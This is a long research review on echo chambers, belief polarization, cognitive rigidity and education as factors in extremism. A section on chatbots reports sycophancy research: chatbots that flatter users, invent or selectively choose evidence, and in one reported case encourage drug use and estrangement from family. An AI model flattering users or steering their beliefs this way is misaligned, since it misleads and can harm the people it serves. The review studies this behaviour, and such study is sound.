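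A bubble also makes its members too confident. Suppose a man believes in the Paleo diet and comes to trust certain people because they believe in it too. Their agreement is then almost no evidence that he is right, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because he would not have chosen to trust them if they had disagreed. He can easily forget this if he chose them years ago.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and whose required beliefs include reasons for that difference. He takes the idea from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media and told his listeners why anyone who disagreed with him was dishonest, so they could read a newspaper every day without believing it.

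Outside information should therefore affect people in bubbles and echo chambers differently. Someone in a bubble has no reason to dismiss a source he has never heard of, so a good argument from outside may be enough to change his mind, whereas someone in an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss outside sources. In 2016, Edgar Welch took a rifle into a Washington pizza restaurant to free the child slaves he had read about on an online forum. He found none and gave himself up. Members of the forum decided that he was a paid actor and that the conspiracy was even more powerful than they had thought.

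Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around him were corrupt and that official sources were lying. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that when much of what people hear is deliberate misinformation, trusting only a like-minded group may be their best defence. He adds that if disagreement from well-informed people is a reason to become less confident, agreement from them must be a reason to become more confident. People who agree can therefore all grow more certain without any of them reasoning badly. Begby claims only that polarization can arise this way, and allows that many actual cases involve something worse.

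### Telling members what their critics will say

A group can prepare its members for criticism by predicting it. Begby named this practice in *Evidential Preemption* (2021), and its standard form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". The speaker implies that he has already considered the objection and found it baseless, or that the people who raise it can't be trusted. Members are then unsurprised when they hear the objection, and Nguyen points out that hearing it also makes the leader look like a good forecaster. Begby calls the manipulative use of the technique "epistemic grooming", but he thinks it has honest uses too. For example, a doctor may warn a patient about a false rumour she is likely to meet online.

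Some illustrative numbers show how it works. Suppose a member thinks his group's doctrine has a probability of 0.70. The group has taught him that an outsider would deny it with probability 0.95 if it were true, because outsiders hate the truth, and with probability 0.90 if it were false. He now meets an outsider who denies it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the doctrine is true becomes

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.71.

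Someone else also starts at 0.70 but expects outsiders to deny a true doctrine with probability only 0.20. For her, the same denial gives

(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.34.

She goes from thinking the doctrine likely to thinking it unlikely, while he becomes slightly more confident. Both have done the arithmetic correctly.

If an outsider agreed with the doctrine, the member's confidence would have to fall to 0.54, because he thinks agreement is twice as likely if the doctrine is false. Weighted by how likely he thinks each response is, his confidence after agreement and after denial averages exactly 0.70, so the teaching alone gives him no reason to be more confident. But he expects a denial more than 93 percent of the time, so in practice he will keep hearing denials that slightly raise his confidence and almost never hear the agreement that would lower it.

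### When the same evidence should drive people apart

*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) analyzes when two people can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and they agree on how likely that evidence would be either way, rational people must revise their beliefs in the same direction, wherever they start. They can rationally move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about. Participants in the paper's experiment tended to revise their beliefs in the direction this analysis prescribes.

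In the example, the two people disagree about whether outsiders are hostile. Suppose both agree that hostile outsiders would always deny a true doctrine, that honest ones would deny it 20 percent of the time, and that both kinds would deny a false one 90 percent of the time. The woman assumes that outsiders are honest. The member's figure of 0.95 follows if he thinks there is a 94 percent chance that they are hostile. If he also treats their hostility as unrelated to whether the doctrine is true, their denial raises that chance to 97 percent, so hearing the doctrine criticized makes him trust critics even less, as Nguyen would expect.

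So the case depends on where the member got the 94 percent. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) argues that a prediction of disagreement cannot supply it. If a stranger told you that it was two o'clock but that other people might say four, you would trust her less than if she had just said two. She has told you that others disagree, and you should take that into account at once. By the same argument, the member should already have lowered his confidence when his leader told him that everyone outside denied the doctrine. If he was still at 0.70 afterwards, either he had good independent reasons to trust the leader or he had failed to take the disagreement into account.

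A professor of constitutional law loses little credibility by predicting that television pundits will disagree with her, but more by predicting that other professors will. Butzer concludes that a listener with good reason to trust her over the pundits would have discounted them even without the warning. Begby had already argued, in reply to an earlier critic, that a warning from someone you have reason to trust can give you evidence that a stranger is unreliable, when you would otherwise have taken the stranger seriously. Butzer answers that you also learn from the warning that the stranger disagrees, which should lower your confidence at once, if only slightly.

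Butzer is right about preemption that only predicts what critics will say. But he deliberately leaves aside preemption that discredits the critics, which groups of the kind Nguyen describes rely on heavily. A leader's claim that critics are in the pay of the enemy would, if true, be an excellent reason to ignore them. A follower whose only evidence for the claim is the leader's word is using his trust in the leader to protect that trust.

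### What happens when people see more of the other side

Most research on closed environments measures what people read or watch. Nguyen points out that this provides evidence about bubbles but little about echo chambers, whose members may see plenty of outside news and reject it.

Mild information bubbles are common. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues report data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in 2020. Most of what people saw came from sources that shared their politics, although only a small part of it was about politics or news. In an experiment with 23,377 users during that year's presidential election, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Participants then saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. None of the eight attitudes the researchers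 had chosen to measure, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

That is good evidence against the idea that mixing up people's feeds for a few months would make them more moderate. It is much weaker evidence about extremists. If 1 percent of the participants had become more moderate by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The experiment also changed only part of people's feeds for three months, and left their friends, family and favourite websites as they were.

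In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. About 6 percent watched any video from an extremist channel, and a very small group accounted for most of the viewing time. These viewers tended to have already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and people who did not subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study cannot show how many people the older system had led to these channels.

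Newer experiments also find small effects from recommendations. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and gave some of nearly 9,000 participants increasingly one-sided suggestions. Their political opinions hardly changed, at least in the short term. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) varied hostility instead of slant. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, they changed how many posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes appeared near the top of 1,256 X users' feeds. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which fits Nguyen's view that teaching people to distrust the other side does more damage than leaving out its views.

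His prediction that exposure can backfire has mixed support. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that repeated messages from the opposing party. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. But when David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month in 2020, the viewers learned things Fox had not covered, became more moderate on several issues and were more inclined to think Fox would hide a mistake by Donald Trump. Most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and many of the changes faded. Jamieson and Cappella had used Fox as an example of an echo chamber, so at least some of its regular viewers were still open to an outside source when they watched it for hours instead of seeing it in brief hostile posts.

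### Chatbots that agree with their users

An AI chatbot can give a person one-sided evidence without the involvement of any group or doctrine. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter "sycophancy". *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. By early 2026 a support organization, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident in outlandish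 beliefs.

Such cases cannot show how often this happens or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Experiments give better evidence of cause, though of smaller effects. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people in three experiments talk with chatbots about political topics. Brief conversations with agreeable ones made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants also tended to consider the agreeable chatbots unbiased. (Dialogues in which a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory can weaken belief in it.)

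Chandra and colleagues asked whether careful reasoning would protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. They simulated an ideal Bayesian who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The sycophantic chatbot is not designed to favor either answer.

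Each piece of evidence points to the truth 60 percent of the time and away from it 40 percent, so one report changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A user who starts from even odds needs 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one to become 99 percent confident in the falsehood. The researchers call this level of false confidence a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each degree of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. A 2025 study they cite put the rate of sycophancy for leading models at 50 to 70 percent. The researchers then tried two remedies, a chatbot that can report only facts and a user who knows that it may be flattering her.

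| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent evidence | Spirals rise with sycophancy and reach half of all conversations | Far fewer spirals; above the impartial baseline when 10 to 50 percent of replies are sycophantic, falling at higher rates |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals, but they still rise with sycophancy | Few spirals, but still above the baseline when at least 20 percent of replies are sycophantic |

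A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user with true facts by choosing which ones to report. When she voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot has two facts to choose from and reports a supporting one if either qualifies, which happens 64 percent of the time. She treats each report as a random draw from the evidence, so on average she moves further from the truth whenever she voices the false opinion.

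Knowing about the flattery helps most when the chatbot flatters so often that the pattern is obvious. Selected truths are harder to detect than inventions, and they mislead informed users more effectively. But the harm to informed users has to be small. If a user starts at even odds and is right about how likely each degree of sycophancy is, probability theory limits her overall risk of ever becoming 99 percent confident in the falsehood to about 1 in 99. That limit doesn't apply to a user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and her risk can reach 1 in 2. She reasons ideally from the evidence but is mistaken about how it was chosen.

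The model explains how a suspicion grows once someone takes it seriously better than it explains how a bizarre suspicion starts. Torres presumably did not begin by thinking there was a 50% chance that the universe was false. A simulated user who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would voice the idea about once in 1,000 rounds, and the rest of the time the chatbot would strengthen her belief that the universe was real. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. Their simulated user also cannot ask a friend, which is how many people would find out that they were wrong.

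### Whether people are responsible for their sources

Quassim Cassam objects to excusing extremists in this way. As Nguyen describes his argument, Cassam imagines a man called Oliver, who thinks the September 11 attacks were an inside job and can cite many websites that say so. Better sources were just as easy to find. Cassam says Oliver trusted these websites because he is gullible about conspiracy theories, cynical about the mainstream media and closed-minded. In *The Vices and Virtues of Extremism*, Cassam (2021) develops the related idea of an extremist mindset, which also partly explains extremism by the person's own traits. The YouTube data support his view on this point, since the people who watched extremist channels were mostly resentful already and had often subscribed. People may also choose sources that tell them what they want to hear.

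Nguyen answers with the example of a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to one echo chamber. She can't be blamed for trusting them as a child. When she later meets outsiders, she investigates them, checks their claims against what she already believes and rejects those who seem unreliable. She is curious, hard-working and independent, but these virtues lead her further astray because she judges new sources by her false beliefs. Levy goes further in *Bad Beliefs* (2022), arguing that bad beliefs in general come from rational people responding appropriately to the evidence they have. *The Rationality of Fundamentalist Belief* takes a middle position, that such environments also cultivate intellectual vices. If so, a closed-minded member may have become closed-minded by living there.

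Cassam could accept much of this. He distinguishes being responsible for a belief from being to blame for it, and allows that someone who acquired bad habits of thought in childhood may not be to blame. The remaining dispute is whether a person with better habits would have reached different beliefs in the same circumstances.

For Nguyen's teenager, the answer may well be no, at least for a long time. But most of the people in earlier sections, unlike her, joined as adults after years of hearing other views. Nguyen says that someone who abandons good sources for the comfort of an echo chamber is usually at fault. Al-Muhajiroun's recruits knew too little about Islam to judge Omar Bakri Mohammad's scholarship, and that was hardly their fault. But they could have seen that his courage was not evidence of learning, and that the many British Muslims who dismissed him often knew the religion better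 than the recruits did.

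## The view that rigid thinking draws people to extreme beliefs

Al-Muhajiroun's recruits knew that most British Muslims dismissed their teacher, but this made little difference to them. Perhaps some people are slow to change their minds about everything, including religion. This idea dates from the 1940s. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that a person's prejudice mostly reflects how he thinks about everything. If he was right, psychologists should be able to predict who holds extreme beliefs from tests with no political content, such as card sorting.

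### How psychologists measure rigid thinking

"Rigid thinking" can mean a motive, called the need for closure, or a lack of ability, called cognitive rigidity. The need for closure is the wish for a firm answer and discomfort with ambiguity. According to *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, people with a strong need for closure quickly "seize" on information that lets them reach a judgement, then "freeze" on it and ignore what they learn later. Cognitive rigidity is difficulty in switching between ways of thinking when the rules change. A person may have only one of these, such as someone who can see a question from several sides but hates doing it.

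Researchers measure the need for closure with questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. But people may not know how rigid they are, and correlations with political attitudes tend to be larger in studies that use such self-reports. Zmigrod, Rentfrow and Robbins (2019) therefore used tasks that measure performance in *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes*.

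The best-known test of mental flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The participant has to match each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of figures. Nobody tells her which rule applies, so she has to work it out from whether the computer marks each match right or wrong. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. A rigid person keeps using the old rule for longer than a flexible person does.

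In another task, participants looked for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". American participants also listed uses for a brick and for a newspaper, with 90 seconds for each object. Their flexibility score was the number of categories their ideas fell into.

### Inflexibility and willingness to fight or die

Zmigrod and colleagues gave these tasks to 304 people in Britain and 743 in the United States, and asked them about violence on behalf of their country. Five statements measured willingness to fight, including "Hurting other people is acceptable if it means protecting the United Kingdom". One statement, about sacrificing one's life to save another group member, measured willingness to die. A negative correlation means that less flexible people were more willing to fight or die.

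| Task | Fight, UK | Fight, US | Die, UK | Die, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | -0.22 | -0.13 | -0.04 (not significant) | -0.01 (not significant) |
| Linking words | -0.24 | -0.23 | -0.21 | -0.07 (not significant) |
| Uses for objects | not given | -0.20 | not given | -0.08 |

The link between flexibility and willingness to fight is consistent but modest. With a correlation of -0.24, about 58 percent of the less flexible half of the population would be more willing to fight than the median person, compared with 42 percent of the more flexible half. The link with willingness to die is weaker, and card-sorting performance does not predict it.

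Zmigrod and colleagues also report that their statistical models accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in willingness to die. The figure is this high mainly because people who would fight for their country are also more likely to say they would die for it, so it doesn't show that rigidity has a much stronger effect. In these models, inflexibility can influence willingness to die only through such attitudes.

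The British participants also said whether they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save five fellow citizens. Those who said yes were no less flexible than those who said no. Among those who said yes, the less flexible were more certain they would jump (r = -0.33 for card sorting). That result comes from a small subgroup, but it suggests that rigidity may affect how sure people are of a choice more than which choice they make.

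Agreeing with these statements does not make someone an extremist. A soldier or firefighter might well say he would die to save a fellow citizen, and one of the five statements about fighting concerns defending someone from a physical threat.

### Poor insight into one's own errors

People also need to notice when they might be wrong. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, measured this ability with a task unrelated to politics. Participants saw two squares filled with flickering dots for less than a second and judged which had more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71 percent of the time. After each judgement, participants said how confident they were, and earned more money if their confidence matched their accuracy.

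Metacognitive sensitivity measures how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Someone who is 90 percent sure of every answer has none. Someone who is 95 percent sure when she is right and 75 percent sure when she is wrong has a lot, although both are overconfident on average.

Participants then filled in questionnaires on politics, dogmatism and authoritarianism. In a first sample of 381 Americans, the more dogmatic and intolerant people had lower metacognitive sensitivity (β = -0.12), meaning their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right. A second sample of 417 gave nearly the same result (β = -0.13). These people judged the dots as accurately as everyone else and were not more confident overall.

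In another round, participants saw more dots after choosing a square and before rating their confidence. The extra dots raised dogmatic people's confidence about as much as anyone's when their choice had been right, but lowered it less than other people's when it had been wrong. In the statistical model that best explained these differences, people with radical attitudes gave extra weight to the square they had already picked. This is a small version of the commitment effect, although the earlier choice had required no sacrifice.

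These effects are tiny, since metacognitive sensitivity accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation in dogmatism. Rollwage and colleagues argue that the true link may be stronger because judging dots is so different from judging politics, and that small biases could add up over years of hearing evidence. Both are possible, but an hour-long experiment cannot show either.

*Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, a related paper from the same research group, points the same way. In two further samples, of 370 and 364 Americans, dogmatic people looked for less additional information when they were unsure. Outside the group, Geiser (2026), in a Trinity College Dublin master's thesis titled *Investigating the relationship between meta-Cognition and Political Extremism*, compared 57 people with more moderate or more extreme politics on a task with moving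 dots. The more extreme participants were more confident, but they were no more rigid and had no less insight into their errors. A study would need about 460 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as Rollwage's, so Geiser's failure to find one is weak evidence against it.

### Humiliation and the need for closure

In significance quest theory, humiliation contributes to radicalization by increasing the need for closure. Webber, Babush and colleagues (2018) argue in *The road to extremism* that humiliation makes people unsure of themselves, so they want certainty, and extremist ideologies offer a clear way to regain respect. They surveyed imprisoned extremists in the Philippines and Sri Lanka and ran experiments with Americans. According to ISSEP's *Living on the Edge*, participants in the experiments who had been made to feel less significant reported a greater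 need for closure, which was associated with more extreme political views.

The experiments are good evidence that humiliation can raise the need for closure, because the researchers decided who felt humiliated. They are weaker evidence that the need for closure then pushes people to extremes, because the researchers didn't randomly assign that need. Humiliation might also have made people angry, and the anger might have pushed them to extremes instead.

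If the need for closure rises after a humiliation, it is partly a temporary state that anyone can experience, so a normally open-minded person could still seize on extreme beliefs during a difficult period.

### Whether rigidity belongs to the right or to both extremes

After the Second World War, Theodor Adorno and his colleagues tried to explain prejudice and authoritarianism. Their book *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) linked rigid thinking to the political right, and many later studies found the same link. A rival view is that rigidity goes with extreme politics on the left or the right, because any extreme ideology offers simple answers. A third view is that no political group is more rigid than another, since everyone resists information that threatens their own side.

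A 2023 meta-analysis by Thomas Costello and colleagues, with 187,612 participants, found that the association between conservatism and rigidity varied enormously from study to study, but was more reliable for social than for economic conservatism. The problem is partly that some questionnaires meant to measure rigidity include political opinions. If respect for tradition raises a person's rigidity score, conservatives who respect tradition will score as more rigid however flexibly they think.

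Costello then joined researchers from all three camps in Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and dropped every one that any member thought was flawed. That left one measure, how much people change a belief when they see evidence.

Participants rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100. One person might read that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read a short report of university research supporting the claim and rated the claim again. The two studies had a total of 6,181 participants, and for the second, researchers deliberately recruited many people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

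Participants moved towards the evidence by about 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the study and their politics. People one standard deviation more conservative shifted less by about 1 point or under, and people one standard deviation more extreme shifted less by 1 to 1.5 points. Moderates changed their minds most. The far right changed least on general and social ideology, but on economic issues people with very left-wing attitudes changed less than those with very right-wing attitudes.

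Bowes and colleagues agreed on these numbers but disagreed about which theory they supported. They also agreed that the effects were too small to have much practical use. The measure is also questionable, because changing one's beliefs only a little after reading about one study can be sensible, especially for someone who already knows the subject.

Rollwage's questionnaires help explain why the argument has lasted so long. In all three of his American samples, people at both ends of the political spectrum were more dogmatic and intolerant than people in the middle, while authoritarianism rose steadily from left to right. A researcher would therefore have linked rigidity to both extremes by measuring dogmatism, but to the right by measuring authoritarianism.

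### Whether rigidity comes before extremism

Almost all of this evidence comes from testing people once. *A critical evaluation and research agenda* points out that psychologists often call personality traits the "underpinnings" of ideology, and that they base this mostly on surveys in which adults describe their traits and their politics at the same time.

Zmigrod and colleagues compared their American model with a reversed one, in which the attitudes came first and rigidity second. The original fitted the data far better. But the reversed model also left out any direct link between willingness to fight and willingness to die, which are strongly related, so it would have fitted badly whichever way the influence ran between rigidity and attitudes. The researchers leave open whether commitment to an ideology makes people less flexible.

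The best evidence that differences in the brain precede extreme beliefs comes from people with brain injuries. *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs* (Deverson, Delfabbro and Balzan, 2026) describes research on American Vietnam War veterans, in which those with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex were more accepting of radical opinions. The opinions are unlikely to have caused the injuries. But such damage can affect emotion and judgement as well as flexibility, and few extremists have brain injuries.

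Some evidence also suggests that causation can run the other way. Deverson and colleagues cite research in which good experiences with members of other groups made people more flexible. If contact has this effect, a high-control group that keeps its members away from outsiders might make them more rigid, and a psychologist who tested them later would mistake a result of membership for its cause.

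A third factor could produce the correlation too. Zmigrod's models controlled for age, gender and education but not intelligence, and the card-sorting score counted all errors, whether they came from clinging to an old rule or from not paying attention. Careless participants are a particular worry in online studies. Suppose 95 percent of participants are careful, sort 80 percent of the cards correctly on average, and average 2.5 out of 7 on willingness to fight, with standard deviations of 10 points and 1.2. The other 5 percent click at random, so they sort 35 percent correctly and average 4. The overall correlation would be -0.18 even if rigidity were unrelated to willingness to fight among the careful participants.

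Zmigrod and colleagues removed only people with incomplete answers. This objection is less of a problem for Rollwage and colleagues, who excluded about a quarter of their participants for poor-quality data and found much the same results with those participants included.

Even if rigidity does come first, someone who rarely changes his mind should be hard to recruit if he grew up with moderate beliefs. Cognitive rigidity therefore explains why people stay in an extreme movement better than why they join. The need for closure is a better explanation for conversion, because it makes a person quick to settle on a new answer when something has made him doubt his old one, and slow to reopen the question afterwards.

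A person's rigidity may also depend on the topic. Deverson and colleagues suggest that sorting cards, an unemotional task, involves different abilities from rethinking extreme beliefs, which are usually emotional. A militant might therefore change rules easily in a card game and still be unable to reconsider his cause. They found 43 relevant studies, but only a few measured support for violence.

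### Whether more reflection would help

On this view, people radicalize because they reflect too little rather than too much, which could mean two things. Someone with a strong need for closure stops thinking too soon, so more time might help if he could be persuaded to use it. Someone with poor insight might think for as long as anyone else and still not notice his mistake. Lester, the graduate student, had plenty of time to think, since he spent weeks taking his objections to Miss Lee.

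Asking people to reflect has not reliably made their views more moderate. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that asking people to explain how a policy works made their views on it less extreme, apparently because they discovered how little they understood. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, tried to replicate this three times and failed each time. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another failure from 2023. Asking people how certain they are may even make opinions more polarized, as it did in *Rating our certainty*.

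These were brief exercises with ordinary people, and they don't show that longer or better reflection would fail. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* describes a computer model in which simulated decision-makers favoured information that agreed with their earlier choices, more strongly when they were confident. Those with good insight lost confidence after a mistake and became more open to correction, but insight helped only when it drew on information that was partly independent of the original decision. This suggests that better reflection would also need such information, and that a convert who checks his beliefs using only what led him to them could do so for years without finding the mistake.

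## Whether education and reasoning skill protect people from extremism

Reasoning skill could help a convert find his mistakes sooner, or help him explain them away. If extreme beliefs rest on bad arguments, people who reason well should catch the errors, and extremists should be less educated and worse at reasoning than their neighbours. But people may mostly use reasoning to defend what they or their side already believe, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. In that case, people who reason well should be better at defending their beliefs, and the best reasoners in a group should be the hardest to persuade.

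Politicians have tended to assume that education protects people from extremism. Krueger and Malečková (2003) recount in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, prominent Americans, including Al Gore and George W. Bush, called for more aid and schooling as a way to end terrorism.

### Militants in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories

Krueger and Malečková found little support for the hope that education protects people from extremism. They compared 129 members of the military wing of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who died between 1982 and 1994, with 120,796 Lebanese of similar age from a 1996 survey. The members' biographies came from the movement's own newspaper.

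Of the 78 dead Hezbollah fighters whose education was known, 47 percent had gone to secondary school or further, compared with 38 percent of the population. None was illiterate, but 39 percent had no more than primary schooling, slightly above the population's 36 percent, so fewer fell in between. Many fighters also came from Beirut, where people are better educated. People who had attended secondary school had about 1.3 times the odds of being among the dead fighters before adjustment for region, and about 1.2 times after it. The adjusted figure is not statistically distinguishable from no difference.

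Evidence on Palestinian suicide bombers links extremism more clearly to higher education. Krueger and Malečková describe research by Claude Berrebi, who found that the bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians of comparable age to have finished high school and attended college, and less likely to come from poor families. But Berrebi had education data on only 44 bombers, taken from magazines published by the militant organizations and the Palestinian National Authority. Magazines honouring the bombers as martyrs were probably more likely to mention a degree than failure at school, so the data may overstate how educated the bombers were.

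Polls avoid that problem, but they measure opinion rather than conduct. In December 2001, during the second Palestinian uprising, a research centre in Ramallah interviewed 1,357 adults in the West Bank and Gaza. The last column of this table is calculated from the centre's results.

| Schooling | Support armed attacks on Israeli targets | Terrorism can be justified | No opinion on whether it can | Justify terrorism, among those with an opinion |
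|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 72.2% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 42% |
| Elementary | 80.5% | 37.5% | 9.2% | 41% |
| Middle | 82.1% | 36.9% | 7.8% | 40% |
| Secondary | 86.1% | 39.4% | 9.2% | 43% |

Support for attacks rose with schooling up to secondary level and was also high among people who had studied further. When asked about terrorism, illiterate people were less likely to say that it could be justified, but mainly because more of them had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, education made almost no difference to their answers.

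This fits the explanation that Krueger and Malečková favour, that terrorism is a violent form of political engagement. Educated people are generally more involved in politics, so they may also be more likely to take part in political violence. But at least 72 percent of every group in the poll supported armed attacks, so supporting them did not set anyone apart from the mainstream. The poll can't show how education affects support for violence in places where nearly everyone rejects it.

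### Education in Western democracies

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A negative correlation between education and radicalization means that more educated people were less radical.

| Outcome | Correlation with education | 95 percent confidence interval | Estimates | Participants |
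|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes: support for or justification of violence | -0.07 | -0.10 to -0.03 | 30 | 72,528 |
| Intentions: willingness to use violence | -0.03 | -0.08 to 0.03 | 12 | 5,660 |
| Behaviour: involvement in violence | -0.04 | -0.12 to 0.04 | 13 | 66,247 |

Only the correlation between education and radical attitudes is statistically significant, and it is tiny. If it held in a whole population, about 52 percent of the less educated half would have more radical attitudes than the median person, compared with 48 percent of the more educated half. Thrill-seeking had a much larger correlation with radical attitudes, at 0.31.

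Even this small association may not come from what people learn. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and teenagers who like school and get on with their teachers may both stay in school longer and be less angry at society. Attachment to school had a correlation of -0.13 with radical attitudes, somewhat stronger than the correlation for education itself.

The studies of behaviour behind this average also disagreed far more than chance would produce, and they did not all make the same comparison. Some compared terrorists with the general population, and others compared them with non-violent radicals. Education might make someone more likely to become a radical but less likely to become a violent one, in which case the pooled effect could be near zero. That would fit the comparison by Bartlett and his colleagues, in which non-violent radicals were more likely than violent ones to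 have attended university.

Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries, many of them outside the West. They tested the 12 strongest correlates of radical intentions from the earlier review, which excluded education because its correlation was too weak. They also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. In an exploratory analysis of that group, more educated prisoners reported weaker radical intentions, but education was less than half as strongly linked to those intentions as obsessive commitment to the cause was. The link with education is also hard to interpret, because more educated prisoners may simply be quicker to realize that they should not tell a visitor they would use violence.

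### Whom recruiters choose

Studies of people who carried out attacks reflect both who wanted to join and whom the group accepted. Krueger and Malečková cite interviews that Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, conducted with nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates in the late 1990s. A Hamas leader complained to her about "the hordes of young men who beat on our doors" asking for suicide missions. Groups with more volunteers than they need can choose among them, and they have reasons to prefer educated people. A degree suggests determination and the ability to prepare for a task, and someone who attacks abroad has to pass unnoticed there.

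Selection of this kind could hide a protective effect. Suppose graduates make up a fifth of the young men in a city but only a tenth of the 1,000 who volunteer for a militant group, because education has put many of them off. If the group needs 50 people and gives half the places to graduates, half of its attackers will have degrees. A researcher who compares the attackers with the city's young men will then conclude that education draws people to violence.

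Opinion polls are better evidence about who is attracted to extremism, since no recruiter has chosen the respondents. The Palestinian poll shows no sign that education reduced support for attacks, so selection by recruiters is unlikely to be the only reason so many bombers there were educated. In the OECD countries, education may slightly reduce sympathy for violence while recruiters favour the educated people who still sympathise. That would explain why the correlation with education is clearer for attitudes than for behaviour, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

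### Why so many Islamist radicals were engineers

A person's field of study may matter more than the length of their education. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), Gambetta and Hertog were able to establish the field of study of 178 violent Islamists. Of these, 78 (44 percent) were engineers, three to four times the share expected from the number of engineering students in Islamic countries. This implies that an engineer was roughly five times as likely as another graduate to appear in the sample, though still very unlikely to become a militant.

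Militant groups' need for people who can build bombs does not easily explain the concentration of engineers among Islamist extremists. Left-wing groups used bombs too, but *Engineers of jihad* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2016) found no such concentration among left-wing extremists. Those groups drew heavily on students of the humanities and social sciences, who were rare among the Islamists. The difference could also arise if the movements recruited on different campuses.

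Blocked careers are a more plausible explanation. Engineering was a prestigious degree in much of the Islamic world and admitted only the best students, who then graduated into economies with too few good jobs. These graduates had both high expectations and a grievance, which fits significance quest theory. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had better prospects, did not show the same excess. But engineers were also over-represented among jihadists who lived in the West, where an engineering degree usually leads to a decent job.

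Gambetta and Hertog also use mindset to explain these cases. They think that engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, and that these people find Islamist ideas more appealing than left-wing ones. In their article, they consider the combination of this mindset and thwarted expectations the most plausible explanation. According to Middle East Quarterly, in their later book they mostly reject deprivation as a root cause of Islamist terrorism and conclude that "ideology matters".

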